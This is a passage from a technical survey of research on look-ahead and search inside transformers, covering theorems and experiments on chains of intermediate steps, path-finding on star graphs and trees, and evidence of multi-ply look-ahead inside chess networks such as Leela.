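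He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains of intermediate steps that hold however the model was trained. The first, necessity, applies when a model's finished chain is replaced with filler, random tokens or a copy of the question. The model then produces its answer in one pass over text that a shallow circuit could have supplied, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

The theorem on depth limits a model's accuracy when a shallow circuit imitates its chains. Let η be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, defined as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of chains. The model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most η. If a model solves 90% of A5 problems, every shallow imitator of its chains must have an η of at least about 0.88. An η of 1 would mean that the two never write the same chain. Finally, locality means that a shallow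 circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model needs only one more pass.

### Training with and without a chain

The small models in these experiments had two, four or eight layers. Those trained to write the running product after each element solved the A5 problem with 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. When He et al. replaced this chain of written products, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained further with reinforcement learning, rewarded only for correct answers on sequences of 32 elements, reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chain and about the same accuracy as guessing without it.

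The models without a chain had to give the running product at every position in one pass, and the training data contained the correct product for each. Li and colleagues had introduced this control, because a chain otherwise gives a model more training signal as well as more passes. He and colleagues then measured how far into the series a model stayed at least 90% accurate at every position:

| Layers | Elements tracked in one pass | Accuracy on the final product |
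|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | Collapses at 16 elements |
| 4 | About 30 | Collapses at 64 elements |
| 8 | About 110 | Still 89% at 64 elements |

He and colleagues describe this as the number of sequential steps a pass can perform, but two layers cannot multiply eight elements one after another, so the models must combine some of them in parallel. The models also use fewer layers than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages, which needs 17 layers for eight elements and 33 for 110, though that construction must always be correct.

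Going from two layers to four made the range almost four times as long, which is what would happen if each layer doubled it. At that rate, four more layers would have extended the range to nearly 500 elements, but the longest series in this comparison had 128. The figure of 110 may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the depth of the network. At 256 elements, the training budget was too small even for Z60.

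The theorem gives no length at which accuracy must collapse, so these lengths also depend on training. Models trained only on final answers learned nothing, not even addition modulo 60 with eight numbers. Four-layer models that wrote only every second product also did no better than guessing, although each step required multiplying only three elements. Four layers can track about 30 elements without writing any intermediate steps, so the depth limit cannot explain this failure.

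The minimum chain length for A5 is still unknown. He and colleagues conjecture that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision need at least about n/log n tokens, but their depth theorem shows only that the number of sequential steps must grow.

### What erasing a chain can show

He and colleagues also gave four open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the A5 problem in words. The prompt described an object, a list of rotations and a table of what each rotation does. With chains of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. When filler replaced the chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length.

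The models fell just as far on Z60 and A4 × Z5, whose ceiling is 100%, so the earlier drop may not reflect the ceiling. They also lost accuracy on counting marked items in a text, a task well within TC0. With 16 items of context, filler reduced the largest model's score from 97% to 17%. He and colleagues had expected little change on these easier tasks and say they were wrong. Their theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy after erasure, so a model that has learned to do its work in the chain can drop to guessing on a problem that it could solve in one pass with different weights.

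The same problem affects their tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on AIME, a harder competition for American school students. Replacing the chain with filler lowered four open models' scores on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. Nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks, and it isn't clear how to define one for 500 fixed problems, since the input length does not grow and a table of 500 answers would solve them all.

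The drop establishes that these models needed the content of their chains. They still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, so at least that much is possible without the chain, whether by calculating within a pass or by recalling an answer. But He and colleagues go too far in treating the lost problems as ones that need a chain, because another model, or the same model trained differently, might solve some of them directly.

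Partial chains are somewhat more informative. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, it solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems. The text it kept already contained the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. This fits a model that mostly copies an answer it has already written and can finish little of the calculation in its last pass.

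Shuffling the sentences of a chain at that stage changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. Their analysis does not support that explanation, since they construct two transformers that write identical chains, one of which keeps perfect accuracy after a shuffle while the other does no better than guessing. A drop after shuffling may only mean that the model never learned to read shuffled text.

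### When a policy makes many moves

A policy that plays a whole game also runs many passes in sequence. The policy's input determines how much information can carry over from one pass to the next. The proofs above concern language models, so applying them to games is an inference from the mechanism.

When a language model plays chess by continuing a list of moves, each move it writes enters the first layer of the next pass, like any other token. But a choice among 30 legal moves carries at most about 5 bits, and a model that chose moves to store information instead of to play well would soon lose. The model can also read the vectors it computed on earlier turns, but only in layers above the ones that produced them.

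A move can still pass a result to the next forward pass when the result is the move itself. In the knight puzzle, a model that has found the mate and played the knight to g6 doesn't need to store the rest of the line. After Black takes the knight, the mate is one ply away, and the next pass can find it from the new position.

A network that receives only the current board has no list of earlier moves and no vectors from earlier passes. Those passes can affect its choice only through the position, as when a pawn has advanced to prepare an attack. A shallow circuit can compute the network's choice from the board alone, no matter how many moves have been played. The network can still carry out a plan much longer than its look-ahead if each position along the way is enough to identify the next move.

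When the position alone does not give the network enough information, it may start one of two good plans and then switch to the other. Unless it chooses at random, it also plays the same move whenever a position recurs, so it can get stuck in a loop. Ma and Sojoudi's search depends on a written record for this reason. With only the current node as input, the network would have no record of which neighbours it had already tried, and it would pick the same one every time it returned.

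## Experiments that train transformers to search

Theorists chose by hand the weights in the constructions for path following and reachability. Several groups have tested whether gradient descent finds comparable weights, mostly by training small transformers on graphs and requiring an answer in one forward pass. Their results seem to conflict. One group's six-layer network looked 20 steps ahead, while another could not get a 32-layer network to look four steps ahead. Much of the difference probably comes from the training data.

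### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a path-finding task on star graphs that many later experiments have used. Each graph has a start node in the centre and several branches of equal length. The input lists all the links in random order, then names the start and the goal, which is the last node of one branch. The model has to output the path between them.

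For example, the centre might be node 7, with the branches 7→3→9→4, 7→1→8→2 and 7→5→0→6, and the goal might be node 2. The right first move is to node 1, but the links near the centre don't show this, because nodes 3, 1 and 5 each occur in one link from the centre and one leading outward, and node names are random in each graph. A model that uses only the centre's neighbours is right one time in three, or 1/d of the time with d branches.

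The task is much easier when working backward from the goal. The only link to 2 comes from 8, and the only link to 8 comes from 1. Looking ahead in a star graph therefore only requires following the path back from the goal, and according to the analysis of Tian and colleagues, eight layers are enough for at least 127 such steps.

In 2024, however, every model that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained in the usual way failed on new graphs. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each model reached 100% accuracy on its 200,000 training graphs, which all had the same shape, but found the right path in new graphs of that shape only about 1/d of the time.

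Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard way to train language models. When a model learns to predict the fourth node of a path, its input already contains the first three correct nodes. After the first move, the model can find each node with a single lookup, so it can learn most of the path without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. To confirm that models do this, they placed a random neighbour of the centre at the start of the path. Except on graphs with many branches, the models followed that neighbour's branch to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

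That leaves the first move as the only part of the answer from which the model can learn look-ahead, and there is no partial credit for it. Suppose the model has to combine five operations and has ten candidates for each. If one wrong operation makes the answer random, getting four right is no better than getting none right, and training may have to try up to 10⁵ combinations.

Two changes to the training at least partly removed the problem. In the first, the models wrote the path backwards from the goal. Finding each node then took only a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch succeeded. The second change replaced the path in the input with uninformative tokens, so the models had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and the models learned the nodes closest to the goal first.

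*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) later qualified the original result too. It reports that ordinary transformers can learn the task perfectly if they are also trained to predict the list of links, as well as the path. They still need a great deal of data, and for some graph shapes even that was not enough.

### A circuit that climbs a tree

Teacher forcing does not always prevent look-ahead. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

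Their analysis of its internal vectors found an algorithm that starts at the goal and works backwards. The first layer copies the parent in each link to the position of the child, so one vector holds both ends of the link. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will produce its next node. Each later layer can then find the link that ends in the last node reached and add that node's parent. The network has five layers after the first, so it can climb at most five links.

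To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree, chosen so that the same node was at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only passes on the name of that node, the swap should make no difference. The network did keep almost all of its performance for paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the network uses positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. At these positions it starts climbs from other nodes, and the last layers join the stretches where they overlap. Altering the vectors at these positions after layer 4 had no effect on predictions for paths of up to four links and very little effect at five links, but it clearly changed predictions for longer paths.

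Besides looking ahead, the network applies a rule of thumb in its last two layers that ignores the goal. These layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. Early on a long path this is a good guess, because a child without children can only be the right next step if it is the goal.

This network learned to look ahead under teacher forcing, while the star-graph models did not. A likely reason, though Brinkmann and colleagues do not discuss it, is that a tree can branch at any node, so the network has to choose between children repeatedly as it approaches the goal. Near the end, the choice depends on only one or two links, so each training path contains easy decisions as well as hard ones, whereas a star graph requires only a single decision, of the hardest kind.

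Brinkmann and colleagues examined the circuit only for inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root. They also gave each node one token as a parent and a different token as a child, which makes the lookups simpler than in ordinary text.

### Twenty steps in six layers

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of graphs. These are directed acyclic graphs in which several routes can lead to the same node. The network has to output the next node on a route from the start to the goal. The required look-ahead is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong route, whichever is shorter, because the network can also find the right node by ruling out the others.

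Random graphs are a poor source of training data for this task, since most of them require a look-ahead of only one or two steps. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built what they call a balanced distribution, in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 is equally common and simple features such as the number of links at a node do not give away the answer. In a third set, they used star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches. They trained the same six-layer network on each, with 883 million examples that it never saw twice and without a mask. All the networks then took the same tests, with graphs from the balanced distribution:

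| Training graphs | 4 steps | 5 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Stars of many sizes | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

The largest graphs had 41 nodes, which leaves room for only two 20-step branches, so 49% accuracy at 20 steps is no better than guessing. The network trained on up to 12 steps still reached 96% at 14 steps, but its accuracy collapsed at higher step counts.

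Six layers could not look 20 steps ahead if each added only one step. To find the method the network used instead, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer, and altered the input to see which nodes those weights depended on. In the network trained on balanced data, at least 92% of the examples at every look-ahead fitted an algorithm that merges sets of reachable nodes. As in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the vector for each node stores which nodes it can reach, and each layer can double the distance covered by merging these sets. When they applied the same analysis to an untrained network, they found the algorithm in at most 5% of cases.

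The network had thus learned an inefficient version of doubling, in which only about 70% to 86% of the merges used the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that the network had more layers than it needed for 20 steps, so nothing in training rewarded larger merges. This may also explain why the network trained on up to 12 steps did not continue to 20, even though perfect doubling would have reached 20.

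Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on up to 236 million examples, with 14 runs for each maximum graph size, up to 50 nodes. The share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. The researchers also compared networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not consistently need fewer examples to get past it.

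Saparov and colleagues let the networks write out a depth-first search one node at a time. Three layers were enough for this at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, so a lack of depth does not explain the difficulty.

### One fixed depth

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) returned to star graphs and made the training signal as sparse as possible. The model outputs only the first node on the correct branch. Each training run uses one depth and one number of branches, so the model never sees an easier case. Depth is the number of links from the centre to the goal, so the answer is two lookups back from the goal at depth three and four lookups back at depth five. The paper does not count depth two, where a model can copy the goal's neighbour.

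| Model | How it learned | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | From scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Three examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

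The small transformer solved depth three almost perfectly with two to five branches but failed at depth four with any number of branches. Increasing it to 16 or 32 layers, adding attention heads or using larger vectors did not help. These results agree with the failure reported in 2024 better than they first appear to, because Bachmann and Nagarajan's results for the first node come from branches with four nodes beyond the centre.

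Training had two phases. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which made it as accurate as guessing a branch at random. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise its training graphs. With ten branches, it did not complete the first phase. The large models always completed it, so scale helped with handling more branches. At greater depths, they failed in the second phase, as the small one had.

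The ceilings in the table depend on a particular measure. Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

with k as the number of branches. They count a depth as reached if the score is detectably above zero for at least one of five values of k. Detectably means that guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 they had only 100 test graphs per setting, and with ten branches, 26 correct answers would be enough, compared with 10 from guessing. A ceiling of seven therefore does not mean that GPT-5.4 can reliably look seven steps ahead. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six.

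With so few test graphs, the measure can also miss a weak ability. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.10 and 0.23 at depth six across the five values of k. None of these scores passed, so its ceiling without examples was five. A score of 0.2 would have passed easily with the 2,048 test graphs per setting used for the Qwen models.

At depth five, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but not those with two, three or ten. The fine-tuned GPT-4o solved all but those with four. These failures have no obvious relation to difficulty, so whether a given run finds the solution may depend on luck, and repeated runs might raise the ceilings for fine-tuned models.

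Models that learned the strategy could use it beyond their training depth. Models trained at depth five did better than chance at depths six, seven and eight, although fine-tuned models trained directly at those depths never did. Xu and colleagues give eight as the limit, but they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps past its training depth, which would be nine. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it, as expected if the model starts at the goal, works backwards and runs out of steps.

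Depth was no longer an obstacle once the models could write out their reasoning. When Xu and colleagues trained them to write the nodes from the goal back to the answer, the language models solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly after about 20 training updates.

### Why easy cases matter

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Saparov and colleagues' 20 steps to the mixture of depths in the earlier study's training data. A network that can already look two steps ahead needs only one more round of the same operation to look three or four steps ahead, whereas a network trained on only one depth has to find the whole procedure at once. The closest comparison is with the network that Saparov and colleagues trained on star graphs of many sizes, since it learned from the same kind of graph and was at least 92% accurate at every look-ahead up to 20.

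The two studies also differ in their training data and masking. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times, so it could memorise them. Saparov and colleagues trained their networks on nearly 9,000 times as many different graphs, and used no mask, so every position could read every link. Xu and colleagues say that more data did not raise the ceiling in the open models, but they do not rule out that it could. To isolate the effect of the mixture, someone would have to train one network on both kinds of data, with the same number of new graphs.

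Theory gives some independent support for their explanation. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a chain of k steps, each of which combines a table from the input with a hidden table that the model has to learn. With N possible values per step, learning from final answers alone takes at least N^Ω(k) examples, which is exponential in the length of the chain. This bound applies to methods that have limited computing time and use the data only through averages, as gradient descent roughly does. If training starts with chains of one step and then moves on to two, four, eight and so on, a transformer with depth proportional to log k can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k. Each stage trains the next layer to join two stretches of the chain that the layer below has already learned.

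Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a general measure, called globality degree, of when such learning should fail. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together give a usable hint about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs. A usable hint carries at least 1/n^c bits for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

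The main example uses the rings from the conjecture about distributed computing. Each graph is either one ring of 2n nodes or two rings of n nodes, and the model has to predict whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. In the experiments, training time grew roughly exponentially with n. A transformer with 10 million parameters learned nothing useful for n = 7 or more in 100,000 updates, each with 512 new graphs.

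Abbe and colleagues prove one direction of the conjecture for a variant with either one ring or three. On this variant, an unmasked transformer of polynomial size that starts from random weights cannot learn to beat guessing in a polynomial number of gradient steps. This holds even though a transformer of logarithmic depth could solve the task with the right weights. Adding layers does not lower the globality degree, because it depends only on the data.

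The two phases of training on star graphs fit this picture. The models first learned to identify a neighbour of the centre, which requires only a single link. To learn which neighbour leads to the goal, a model needs nearly all the links on one branch at once. If the training data contain all depths from 1 to 20 equally often, one example in 20 needs only one step, so the model gets a useful signal from the beginning. Applying the theory to star graphs is an inference. The theory describes how difficulty grows but does not predict that learning should stop at depth four.

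According to Abbe and colleagues, written steps can remove the barrier only if training specifies what to write. Giving the model room for extra tokens but rewarding only the final answer leaves the task as hard as before. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning has a similar problem when no attempt succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses star graphs with ten branches of length ten as a test case because existing methods fail on them.

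### Moving written steps inside the network

Training on written steps can also help a model learn to search without writing them. In implicit chain of thought, a model first learns to write every step, and training then gradually removes the steps until only the answer remains. Xu and colleagues applied this to their eight-layer transformer. With two branches, it learned to solve depths four, five and six in one forward pass, although it had never got past depth three when trained on answers alone. Its earlier failures at those depths were therefore not due to having too few layers. It still failed at depth seven with two branches, and at depth four with three or more.

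*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method can work for a version of parity. The answer is the parity of k of the n input bits, but the input does not indicate which k. Without intermediate steps, gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients cannot learn this from a polynomial number of examples. A written chain of thought makes it learnable by computing the parity of the k bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one value is left.

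For k = 8, the complete chain has four results at the lowest level, two above them and the answer at the top. In the first stage, training includes all of these, and the first layer learns to combine pairs of bits. In the second stage, zeros replace the four lowest results, and the second layer learns to build on what the first now computes internally. In the third stage, only the final answer remains. Huang and colleagues prove that log₂ k stages and a polynomial number of examples are enough to train a network with log₂ k layers to give the answer in one pass.

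The proof requires strong conditions, several of which build the structure of the solution into the network. Attention depends only on a token's position, not its content. A fixed function that multiplies two values replaces the trained feed-forward network. A special mask lets each level of the chain read only the levels below it, and gates control what each layer changes. The attention weights are rounded to whole numbers after every training update.

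Parity also differs from search in that the k relevant bits are in the same places in every example, so the network can learn which positions to combine. In a graph search, the result of each lookup determines where to look next. The proof does not cover such dependent lookups, and they may be one reason why Xu and colleagues' small transformer could internalise only a few steps.

### Do small graphs say anything about large models?

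These results may not apply to large language models, which have far more than a million parameters and aren't trained on lists of numbered links. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms. Saparov and colleagues trained models with up to 60 million parameters and allow that search might emerge at much larger scales. They also repeated their experiment with the links written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and learning again became harder as the graphs grew. But those networks were also small and trained from scratch.

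Xu and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. Models with billions of parameters went through the same phases as the small transformer and failed just as abruptly one step beyond their maximum depth. GPT-4o's maximum depth was two steps greater than that of the 1.6-million-parameter network. One would expect a larger increase if pretraining had taught these models a general method of search.

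The GPT-4o figure is weak evidence for a ceiling, though, because it comes from only 100 training graphs per setting. Even with so few, GPT-4o solved depth five almost perfectly for four of the five branch counts, while the small transformer could not learn depth four from 100,000 graphs. Pretraining must have given GPT-4o most of what it needed.

Three examples in a prompt can hardly teach GPT-5.4 a search procedure, so its seven steps reflect what it could already do after ordinary pretraining and later tuning. OpenAI has not described the data in enough detail to compare it with either kind of graph training. Wherever Xu and colleagues could test both, fine-tuned models did at least as well as prompted ones, so they treat GPT-5.4's result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. The result is for a single model from March 2026.

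Xu and colleagues also argue that star graphs are a favourable test because they are simple, so a model that fails on them should fail on harder problems. That holds for carrying out a search, but not necessarily for learning to search. Star graphs that all have the same depth include no easy cases and give no credit for partial progress. Ordinary text and code mix short and long inferences and contain clues that make partial solutions useful. In this respect, pretraining data may resemble the mixtures of Saparov and colleagues more than the fixed depths of Xu and colleagues, although neither study measured this.

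Success on star graphs is also weak evidence about search in general. Ma and Sojoudi observe that most proofs about learning to find paths concern trees, which require little search because only one path connects any two nodes. The experiments with stars and trees also require little search, because a model can avoid every choice by starting at the goal. Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs test reachability, but they contain no opponent, and the input lists every node and link. None of these groups fine-tuned a large pretrained model on a mixture of depths, so their results cannot show whether the five-step limit comes from the models or from how Xu and colleagues trained them.

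## Look-ahead inside chess networks

Unlike the networks in the graph experiments, a chess network plays against an opponent. It is trained to output a good move or an accurate evaluation, not a line of play, so any look-ahead inside it is a by-product of learning to play well.

### Two players without search

Leela's policy network and the largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained have similar depth and strength, although they learned from different data:

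| | Leela's policy network | Ruoss and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 270 million |
| Layers | 15 | 16 |
| Vector size | 768 | 1,024 |
| Input | 64 squares | 79 tokens: the position as text, plus one move |
| Training target | How often a tree search tried each move | Stockfish's values for 15.3 billion pairs of position and move |
| Passes per move played | 1 | 1 for each legal move |
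| Rating among programs | 2292 | 2299 |
| Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.4% |

Ruoss and colleagues measured the ratings and puzzle scores. They describe the Leela network they tested as convolutional, an older design, but its name and dimensions match those of the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied. Sandmann and colleagues later rated that transformer at 2268 on the same scale.

On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was rated 2299 against other programs and 2895 against humans. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Humans often resign lost positions that programs would play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so may be rated on different scales, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters because of this gap.

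Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from its input and training data. It receives no earlier positions, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The training data also gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so play in clearly won positions was not entirely search-free.

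Search still makes either kind of network much stronger. In the same tournament, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. At that rating difference, the version with search would be expected to score about 96% against the version without it.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in small transformers with a fixed number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, although the dip at four layers suggests that something else also affected the results. The deeper networks needed narrower layers to keep the number of parameters fixed, so the plateau does not show that extra depth is useless.

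### Stronger networks since 2024

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) improved on both networks without adding layers. Their largest model has 15 layers and 243 million parameters, and was trained on 500 million self-play games from an earlier Leela network. It reached a rating of 2347 with one pass per move, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer on the same scale. They attribute much of the gain to an attention mechanism that can learn which squares are related in chess, such as those on the same diagonal.

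Monroe and colleagues have since trained a 191-million-parameter successor to imitate Leela. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trains a network of this kind on games it plays against itself without search. The reasoning is that a network trained only on a searching player's games will reach unfamiliar positions when it plays without search.

It is hard to say which search-free network is now the strongest, because the tests use different opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the best recent ones it tested, including Allie 2.0, Maia-3 and Ruoss and colleagues' transformers, between 2230 and 2580, based only on games against Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on a separate scale for chess engines.

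Training on future positions may also help. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict both the next move and how the game will continue. Its rating was 653 points higher than that of a transformer trained to predict only the next move, though that transformer was weak, with a rating of 1075. Diffusion models usually refine their output over several passes, so the gain may not come from computation within a single pass.

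### A budget for one forward pass

A middlegame position is commonly estimated to have about 35 legal moves. At that rate, a full search reaches 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions at two plies, 42,875 at three and about 1.5 million at four.

Based on its dimensions, Leela's network performs roughly 4 billion multiplications in one forward pass. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 numbers and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 1,024, or about 3.9 million weights. The network uses each weight once per square, which over 64 squares and 15 layers comes to 3.8 billion multiplications. Comparing the squares with each other adds a little more. The same calculation for Monroe and Chalmers's largest model gives 12.1 billion, close to the 12.8 billion operations they report.

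Dividing Leela's width and total work equally among the positions at the end of the tree gives:

| Plies | Positions | Numbers per position in each layer | Multiplications per position in the whole pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1,404 | 114 million |
| 2 | 1,225 | 40 | 3.3 million |
| 3 | 42,875 | 1.1 | 93,000 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 0.03 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 52.5 million | 0.001 | 76 |

Jenner and colleagues use a weak chess network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. If it uses each parameter once per square, one evaluation takes about 25 million multiplications. The multiplications in one Leela forward pass would be enough for about 160 such evaluations, which would cover every position after one ply but not after two.

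A cruder evaluation, such as adding up the values of the pieces, would take less computation. It needs at most 64 additions per position, so the network would have enough total computation for it even after four plies. But at that depth, about 30 positions would have to share each number in a layer. A conventional program avoids this by examining lines one after another and reusing the same memory, but a forward pass has only 15 layers in which to do so.

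If each ply took three layers, 15 layers would be enough to search five plies. But a complete five-ply tree would leave 76 multiplications for each position, or about one per square. Width and total computation therefore limit exhaustive search to two or three plies, before the network runs out of layers.

An efficient search could do more with the same amount of computation. Neighbouring positions differ by only a move or two, so Stockfish's evaluation network saves time by updating only what has changed. Alpha-beta pruning, the usual way to skip irrelevant lines, needs to evaluate as few as 2,449 of the 1.5 million positions four plies ahead. That would leave 20 numbers and 1.6 million multiplications for each position evaluated. But it reaches this minimum only if it tries the best moves first, and it uses the result of one line to decide which others to skip, which again requires sequential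 steps.

A few selected lines fit easily in one forward pass. Ten lines of seven plies contain 70 positions, which leaves 702 numbers per layer and 57 million multiplications for each position, more than twice what Little Demon 2 uses. Choosing the right ten lines is the hard part, and the network would have to do that mostly by learned rules.

### One copy of the circuit per candidate

The budget assumes that the network can divide its work freely, but the network's weights limit this. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a transformer cannot reuse the same weights to evaluate many candidates at one token position. A program can call one evaluation function 35 times, but at a single token position each layer applies its weights only once, to one vector. To evaluate 35 candidates described in that vector, the layer needs 35 copies of the evaluating circuit, each connected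 to a different part of the vector.

In Leela's network, each feed-forward layer has 1,024 hidden units, so 35 copies would get 29 each. Training would also have to produce each copy separately, because improving one does not improve the others.

The argument is strongest for a language model that has to choose among options at the last token, after reading them all. Candidates at different token positions can share weights, since every position passes through the same layer. A chess network has 64 token positions, one for each square, so moves to different squares can use different ones. But several pieces may be able to reach the same square, and board positions later in a line of play have no tokens of their own. The argument implies that a broad search inside one pass would need many weights, but it doesn't prove such a search impossible, because small, rough copies might be good enough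 to discard most moves.

### Finding future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues sought evidence that Leela looks ahead along at least one line of play. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. To exclude puzzles that simple rules could solve, they dropped any in which a weaker network, Little Demon 2, gave one of the solver's moves more than 10% probability. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, and Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to difficult positions that Leela solves and in which the reply is fairly obvious. They do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

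Jenner and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which tests whether the network needs the information in a particular vector. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a version altered so that the winning move no longer worked. They then repeated the first run but replaced one square's vector, at one layer, with its counterpart from the altered run. If the winning move lost probability, the original vector must have held something the network needed. Each alteration moved one piece or added or removed a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected Little Demon 2, because a simple rule would probably have missed such changes.

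The knight puzzle was altered on h6, and replacing the vector for that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, h4, where the rook gives mate on the third ply, became important. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands on the first ply.

The averages over all puzzles had the same order. At layer 10, replacing the vector for the third ply's destination lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The reduction for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first ply's destination, averaged 0.55.

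Unlike a correlation, patching shows that the network uses the information it has stored on these squares, but it does not show what that information is. The vector for h4 might represent a rook arriving there after the pawn has captured the knight, or only a general danger to the king from that square.

One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, often carries information from the destination square of the third ply to that of the first. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues set only the weight linking these two squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a drop that would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

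They also identified 78 of the network's 360 heads that follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. For puzzles with lines longer than three plies, they took the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply and blocked information leaving the square it moves to. They left the link between that square and the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not readily work out what the piece would do next. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

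Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal vectors. Given the first move's destination, the probe predicted the destination of the best move two turns ahead (the third ply). Using the vectors after layer 12, it was right in 92% of unseen puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the higher score cannot come from the probe computing the line itself.

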